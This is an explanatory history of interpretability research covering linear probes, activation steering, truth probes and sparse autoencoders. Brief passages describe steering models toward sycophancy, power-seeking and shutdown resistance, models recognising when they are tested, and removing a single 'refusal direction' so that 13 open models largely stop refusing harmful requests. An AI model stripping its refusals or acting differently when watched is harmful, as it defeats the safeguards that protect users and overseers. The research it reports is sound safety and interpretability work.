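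Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The broader debate is about how many features are linear. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, distinguish a weak hypothesis, that some features are linear, from a strong one, that all are, and find much better support for the weak one. They cite the original Othello result as evidence for nonlinear representations, but the "mine" and "yours" probes largely undercut that evidence. A better example is the 2024 finding by Engels, Michaud and colleagues that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions.

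Whether a representation is linear also depends on what researchers count as the feature. A neuron whose activation equals the square of a distance represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents distance squared, which is the quantity that appears in the law of gravity.

### Activation addition

Earlier researchers had found steering vectors for language models by gradient descent. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that subtraction could be enough. They posted their method, activation addition, online in May and followed it with a paper in August, now called *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. The method has four steps:

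1. Choose two prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a steering vector.
4. Multiply the vector by a coefficient, add it to the residual stream of a new prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue.

In symbols:

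*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

If the activations at one position were (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate", the difference would be (2, −1), and a coefficient of 5 would add (10, −5). The original experiments used GPT-2 XL, where each vector has 1,600 numbers. The team added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5 and gave the model the prompt "I hate you because". The model's continuation called the reader a coward without steering and a wonderful person with it.

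They ran more systematic tests with a vector for weddings. It made GPT-2 XL better at predicting sentences about weddings and barely changed how well it predicted unrelated sentences. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also worked better than putting the word "weddings" in front of the text, though a single word is a weak prompt.

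Direction mattered more than size. A random vector as large as the one for "Anger" minus "Calm" left the text much the same. But the team's examples were the best of three attempts, and they also published a list of failures:

- "Love" worked badly unless they subtracted something from it.
- "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect.
- They could not find a vector for speaking French in about an hour of trying.
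- A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 ruined the text, yet an anger vector with a coefficient of 2,000 did not.
- A vector meant to make the model follow the word "goose" with a special phrase produced gibberish.

The last failure points to a general limit of steering. The team could use it to make the model mention something or change its tone, but not to give conditional instructions.

An October 2024 revision of the paper added tests on newer models. Turner and colleagues reported that steering lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. These gains were modest compared with the striking examples from GPT-2 XL, and OPT's text also became less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

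### Averaging over hundreds of pairs

A vector from one pair of prompts contains every difference between them, including accidental ones. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise in December by averaging over hundreds or thousands of pairs. Each pair repeats a multiple-choice question, once with the answer that shows a behaviour and once with the answer that does not. They recorded the activations *a* at the answer letter and took the mean difference:

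*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(question, matching answer) − *a*(question, opposite answer)]

Suppose the answer matching the behaviour is A in one pair and B in another. The first pair's difference is the behaviour plus the difference between the letters A and B, and the second pair's is the behaviour minus that letter difference. Averaging the two cancels the letter difference and leaves only the behaviour.

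Activation addition added its vector at a few positions, usually at the start of the prompt, and relied on attention heads to carry the effect to later positions. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, so it acts directly on each token of the answer.

The team tested the method on the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open chat model. The behaviours included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), seeking power and resisting shutdown. Steering had a modest effect on multiple-choice answers and a larger one on free-form answers, which another model, Claude 2, rated. It reduced general ability only slightly, lowering the average probability of the correct answer by at most 0.06 on 285 questions from a broad knowledge test.

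The comparison with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples, was more contentious. When the team posted early results, Ryan Greenblatt asked how they knew that steering had done more than fine-tuning could. He suspected that Meta had never trained the model against obvious sycophancy. Rimsky and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions. It learned to pick the intended answer 95% of the time, but the training had only a weak effect on its free-form answers. Sycophancy in those answers rose by 4% when they trained for it and fell by 7% when they trained against it. Adding the vector to the model trained for sycophancy raised it by another 19%.

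This shows that fine-tuning and steering can be combined to make a model more sycophantic. Reducing sycophancy was the more useful goal, but each method alone brought it close to zero, so there was no room to measure a further benefit from combining them.

The comparison with prompting had similar problems. A few sycophantic examples in the prompt increased sycophancy more than the vector did. The vector was better at reducing it, but the team had not tried the obvious step of telling the model not to be sycophantic. Every test also used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that already included a request for honesty. Nina Rimsky accepted this criticism. The 2024 conference version added a comparison with system prompts and reported that steering still had an effect when combined with them.

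Kenneth Li, who had led the Othello work, published *Inference-Time Intervention* with colleagues in June 2023. The method uses linear probes to find the attention heads whose activations best separate true from false answers, then shifts only those heads' activations while the model generates text. It is more selective than CAA, which changes the whole residual stream at one layer, but it needs a probe for each head.

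### Representation engineering

In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) proposed making such directions the main object of study. To find a direction, researchers write pairs of prompts that make the model process a concept, for example by telling it to answer honestly in one version and dishonestly in the other. They record the activations, usually at the last token, and subtract the activations in each pair. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most, called a "reading vector". To score new text, they multiply its activations by the vector entry by entry and add up the results.

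They also tested several ways to control a model. The simplest adds or subtracts the reading vector, and another removes whatever part of the activations lies along it. A third computes a "contrast vector" for each new input by running the input under two opposite instructions, such as to answer truthfully and untruthfully, and taking the difference between the resulting activations. This more than triples the computation, so they also trained small additions to the model's weights to imitate the effect.

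Zou and colleagues' best-known result is a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Contrast vectors raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat's score from 35.9% to 54.0%. The 35.9% comes from the standard scoring method, which takes the answer the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. When Zou and colleagues instead asked the same model to rate how truthful each answer was, it scored 50.3% without steering, only 3.7 points lower than with contrast vectors. The evidence for steering is stronger for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.9% with contrast vectors and 32.2% with the ratings.

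The team overstated its findings when it took the low standard scores as a sign that the models were often dishonest, meaning that they knew the right answer and gave another. A model can assign a high probability to a popular misconception without lying, because the misconception can be a likely piece of text. The team's lie detector also responded when a model merely discussed the consequences of lying.

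The paper also argued that circuits probably could not fully explain neural networks, even in principle. Finding them took too much manual work, and networks of this type often keep working after researchers remove whole layers. Each layer seems to refine a shared representation slightly, which the paper considered incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. It compared its approach to neuroscience research on activity across populations of neurons instead of connections between individual cells.

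Evidence from Othello-GPT weakens this argument. Nanda and colleagues saw the same gradual refinement in that model, but could still trace part of the board representation to particular attention heads. Mechanistic researchers adopted the tools more readily than the argument. In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, including Nanda, found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. When they removed it from 13 open models, the models largely stopped refusing.

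### Probes for truth

A probe that could read what a model takes to be true would be especially useful if the model learned to deceive people. But people cannot label the right answers to questions that are too hard for them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. A probe assigns each statement a probability of being true, and training minimises a loss with two terms:

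loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first term is for consistency and penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. The loss is 0 + 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 + 0.25 when both are 0.5. Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

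In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many features other than truth satisfy both terms of the CCS loss. Suppose half the questions end with "banana" and half with "shed". A probe can assign 1 to yes and 0 to no after "banana", and the reverse after "shed". Its answers are consistent and confident, so its loss is zero, but it has learned only which word came last. When the team added such words to film reviews, CCS often detected the word instead of whether the review was positive. It could also detect the stated opinion of a fictional character. This is a serious problem for the method's original purpose, because a probe might equally find what a person would believe, and nobody could tell the difference without labels.

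In October, Marks and Tegmark had taken a less ambitious approach in *The Geometry of Truth*, using labelled statements that were plainly true or false, such as claims about which country a city is in. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others, so the result did not depend on a single dataset. Adding the direction found by the probes to the model's activations made the model treat false statements as true, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

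The most effective direction for these interventions was the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, classified statements about as accurately, but the direction it found had less effect on the output. Zou and colleagues had found a similar gap for another concept, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction it finds. The truth direction both classified statements accurately and changed the model's output, but only on simple statements that people already knew to be true or false.

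### Later tests and uses

Steering compared less well with prompting once researchers used better prompts. In January 2025, *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested methods for making two of Google's open Gemma 2 models write about chosen concepts. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Differences in means did much better at detecting concepts than at steering.

Steering can also be unreliable. Tan, Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024 that a steering vector's effect varied widely between inputs, and that for some behaviours it often had the opposite of the intended effect. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested several related methods on up to 36 models and found that many models did not improve.

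Larger models may also be harder to steer. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to refusal in three sizes of Llama 2. The peak effect on their fitted curve was about 0.21 for 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. But the curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three model sizes, so it is weak evidence about other models. They also found it easier to make the models refuse less than refuse more.

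AI laboratories have also used steering where a prompt might not work. For example, Anthropic subtracted a test-recognition vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. Telling the model that it was not being tested might only have made it more suspicious. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, added a vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tuned a model on data that would normally produce that trait. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training built less of it into the weights. Once they removed the vector, the trait was weaker than it would have been after ordinary fine-tuning.

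Reading directions has found more use in products than steering has. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work had informed the probes that now help to detect misuse of Gemini. Existing probes had often failed on conversations much longer than those they were trained on, so the team designed new versions for long inputs. They got the best balance of compute and accuracy by pairing a probe that needs little compute with a language model that checks the difficult cases.

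## September and October 2023: sparse autoencoders replace the neuron as the unit of study

Probes and steering vectors find only the properties researchers think to look for. To discover what else a model represents, researchers needed to break its activations into interpretable parts without naming the parts in advance. Neurons were the obvious candidates, but most of the descriptions GPT-4 wrote for them in May 2023 were poor. By October, two teams had each trained a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a model's activations and found parts that were easier to interpret than neurons.

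### Why neurons failed

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in real language models. They trained linear probes limited to a few neurons, sometimes just one, to detect more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. One feature was the phrase "social security", which means something different from its two words apart. Three neurons in the same layer responded to the phrase but responded little to either word without the other. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly. But the neurons' responses overlapped little apart from "social security", so adding their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

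Two-word phrases suit superposition because only one can end at a given token, so their features are never active at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues found the strongest signs of superposition in early layers, which seem to combine tokens into words and phrases.

Some neurons in the middle layers did appear to respond to a single feature. One was active on French text, and setting it to zero raised a 70-million-parameter model's loss on French by 8%, with almost no effect on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. It was also hard to prove that a neuron responded to only one feature. The French neuron responded to French names in text written in other languages, and a researcher would have to search billions of tokens to rule out a rare second trigger.

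An alternative was to train models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic's team spent a good deal of time on this and trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is:

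(1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is:

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. The team concluded that it would have to take ordinary models apart after training.

By then, Anthropic's interpretability work centred on superposition. In January 2023, Henighan and colleagues had found that a toy model trained repeatedly on a small dataset stored the individual examples in superposition, and learned general features only when the dataset was large. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability Dreams*, published in May, described what the team hoped to do once it had solved superposition. But in a note published the same month in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal for this research, the team admitted that it did not really know what a feature was, or how to tell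 how many to look for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations recorded from a finished model, without any labels. They assume that the model represents many features but that only a few are active at a time. In Anthropic's version, the SAE processes each activation vector *x* in two steps:

1. **Encode.** The encoder subtracts a fixed baseline *b*, multiplies the result by a table of weights *W*, adds a constant to each entry and applies a ReLU. This gives a list of feature activations *f*, usually much longer than *x* and mostly zeros.
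2. **Decode.** Each feature *i* has a direction *d*ᵢ of length 1. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds the results to the baseline.

In symbols, with *c* for the constants:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, constants, baseline and directions to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations:

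loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The example of three features in a two-neuron plane shows why this penalty helps find the right directions. If the feature at (−0.5, 0.87) is active at strength 2, the neurons' activations are about (−1, 1.73). An SAE with that direction in its dictionary can reconstruct the vector from a single entry of 2. An SAE whose directions run along the neurons' axes needs two entries, 1 and 1.73, totaling 2.73. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the first has the smaller penalty. The directions must have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making them longer and the activations smaller.

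The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If *λ* is too low, many features are active at once, and the SAE can rebuild the activations well without finding the true directions. If *λ* is too high, too few features are active, and raising it further eventually leaves none active.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how active each feature is. Suppose a feature's true strength is 2 and *λ* is 1. The SAE then minimises (2 − *f*)² + *f*. Setting *f* to 2 gives a loss of 2, but the minimum is at *f* = 1.5, where the loss is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. Later designs address this. The TopK SAE, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, so it doesn't need the penalty.

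### From artificial data to language models

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested the method in December 2022 in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published by Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. They made artificial activations by adding together a few known directions at a time, drawn from a set with twice as many directions as dimensions. To their surprise, a simple SAE recovered nearly all of the directions. It worked over an almost tenfold range of penalties, and with dictionaries up to eight times as large as necessary.

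The results on a small language model were unclear. The team had no known directions to compare with, so they looked for patterns that had accompanied success on the artificial data. One such pattern was that SAEs of different sizes found the same directions, but on the language model they often found quite different ones. The report also very tentatively estimated that a model with 256-dimensional vectors had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure because people read too much into it.

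The three then repeated the experiment on an even smaller model, with 64 neurons per layer. *Minor sparse coding update*, which covers work from January and February 2023, presents the results. This time the patterns looked much more like those from the artificial data. They estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. One was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". They suspected they had not trained the earlier SAEs for long enough.

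In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) moved on to public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Sharkey supervised the project, which MATS supported. The team trained SAEs on the residual stream and used an automated method to score how interpretable the features were. For comparison, they also scored the stream's individual coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that are as statistically independent as possible. Neither method can find more directions than the stream has dimensions.

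SAE features scored well above all of these in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that later features may be best explained by their effect on the output, which the score does not measure. Even in the early layers the scores were far from perfect. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

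They also tested the features on the indirect object task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. They changed a name in the prompt, ran Pythia-410M again, and copied features at one layer from the new run into the original one. They used ACDC to choose which features to copy first. Copying a few SAE features brought the output closer to the new run's output than copying the same number of PCA directions did, and the edits were smaller.

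However, the SAEs lost a good deal of information. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. The method also worked less well in MLP layers, where many features were never active.

### Towards Monosemanticity

Anthropic's paper followed on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues studied a much simpler model in more detail, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on the dictionary with 4,096. Because the model has only one layer, a feature's effect on each logit is almost linear and so easy to calculate.

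They chose a few features to study closely. One seemed to respond to Arabic script, which is easy to check because a simple program can recognise the characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", but another feature was active there.

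The team then checked whether the model used the feature. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they gave the model a list of numbers to continue and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced text that matched their interpretation. This is strong evidence because SAE training does not use the model's output, so it cannot have selected the feature for its effect on that output.

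No neuron matched this feature. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with very little Arabic. When the team trained a second transformer from a different random initialization, and a new SAE on its activations, they found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature. Across all 4,096 features, the median correlation with the best match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

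Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked features that were easy to test. To find out how interpretable a typical feature was, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if a researcher looks only at the strongest activations. The median score for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, which meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about what they represented. Automated tests also favoured the features. In one, Claude used only a description of a feature or neuron to predict which tokens it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

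The team also measured how much of the layer's contribution the features captured. Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 21% of the increase caused by setting them to zero, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. Greenblatt had called for this kind of measure in the discussion of Charbel-Raphaël's post, but here it tests the reconstruction, not the explanations of the features. Testing the explanations would require a language model to predict every feature's activation from its description. For 100,000 features, the team estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens.

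Larger dictionaries divided features into more specific ones, which the team called feature splitting. A dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 4,096 had three. One responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and the third, which puzzled the researchers at first, to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Another dictionary had more than a hundred features mainly for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues thought that dictionaries of different sizes might describe the same structure at different levels of detail, in which case the exact number of features would matter less than they had feared. But Sharkey wrote that SAE features were probably too specific to match the ones the network uses.

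Anthropic's team had reservations too. It had no reliable way to tell whether an SAE was working, other than having people judge the features. Weakly active features fitted their interpretations less well, so the directions could be slightly wrong. The team also worried that training an SAE might cost more than training the model, since an SAE with 100 times as many features as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters.

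Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found many interpretable features. But more than half of all the features were very rarely active, and almost all of these rare features had nearly the same encoder weights. He could not work out what they represented.

### Larger models and random ones

Cost was less of an obstacle than expected. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on GPT-4. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported early signs that SAEs could help improve and interpret steering vectors in GPT-2 XL. The team had previously thought it much more likely that SAEs were only finding clusters in the data.

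Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised that worry again in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe each feature and use the description to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in a text. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. For Pythia-6.9B the results overlapped.

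Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023, with a different result. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights, the SAE found many features for single tokens, such as "file", and others that made little sense. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random versions of their smallest models, and Anthropic's model had only one layer. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, features from random models also responded mostly to one or a few tokens, while features from trained models became more varied in later layers. A feature that is active only on "file" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even though the network did not have to learn anything to produce it.

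High automated scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. The tests on the Arabic feature are stronger evidence because they also measured the feature's effect on the model's output, and a random model has no sensible output to affect.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEs also compared poorly with simpler methods on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets to test whether probes trained on SAE features beat probes trained on raw activations. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of standard probes and then from the same set with SAE probes added. With plenty of training data, the SAE probe won on 14 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the set slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAEs did not help on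 average when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than an ordinary linear probe when the test data differed from the training data, such as when it was in another language.

Google DeepMind had similar results. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAE probes generalised worse to new kinds of data than probes on raw activations, as Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) recount in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*. The DeepMind team then deprioritised basic SAE research.

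One likely cause is feature absorption. Suppose one feature is active on words that start with S and another on the word "snake". The SAE can include "starts with S" in the direction for "snake" and leave the S feature at zero, which reduces the penalty. No one would guess this exception from the S feature's description. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tried to prevent absorption by replacing random tokens with an ellipsis during training, so that features would occur together less predictably. This reduced absorption in most of their tests and made probes generalise better, but probes on raw activations still did best.

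Many features may also have no simple meaning. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) checked whether each feature in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models mainly promoted a group of related tokens, such as "frozen" and "freezer". About a quarter did. The proportion depends on thresholds the researchers chose, and a feature that fails may still be useful to the model, for instance by directing attention. In at least 88% of comparisons, ablating a feature that passed changed the logit of its main token more than ablating a similar feature that failed.

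### What researchers use SAEs for now

Defenders of SAEs can point to some practical successes. In 2024, Marks and colleagues used SAE features to find and remove bias in a classifier, and Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions, and did so more effectively than other methods did. Kantamneni and colleagues note that each study covered a single example and that the quality of the comparisons varied. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that classifiers built on SAE features beat classifiers built on raw activations. But the raw-activation classifiers used only the last token, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that the advantage of SAEs shrank against probes that combined information from every token.

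Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies in October and found that whether an SAE is worth using depends on the task. They recommend starting with an ordinary probe when researchers already know what they want to detect, and first trying a direction taken directly from the model's activations when they want to change its output. On a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a difference in means scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3, although the two edited different layers.

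Lamsiyah and colleagues consider SAEs more useful when researchers do not know what they are looking for, or want one set of features for many questions. Researchers now use SAEs to compare a model before and after further training, to detect answers that a source does not support, and to remove language information from search systems so that a query in one language can find documents in another. OpenAI also used an SAE to find the "toxic persona" feature in 2025. A probe could have detected that feature, but only if someone had already thought to look for it.
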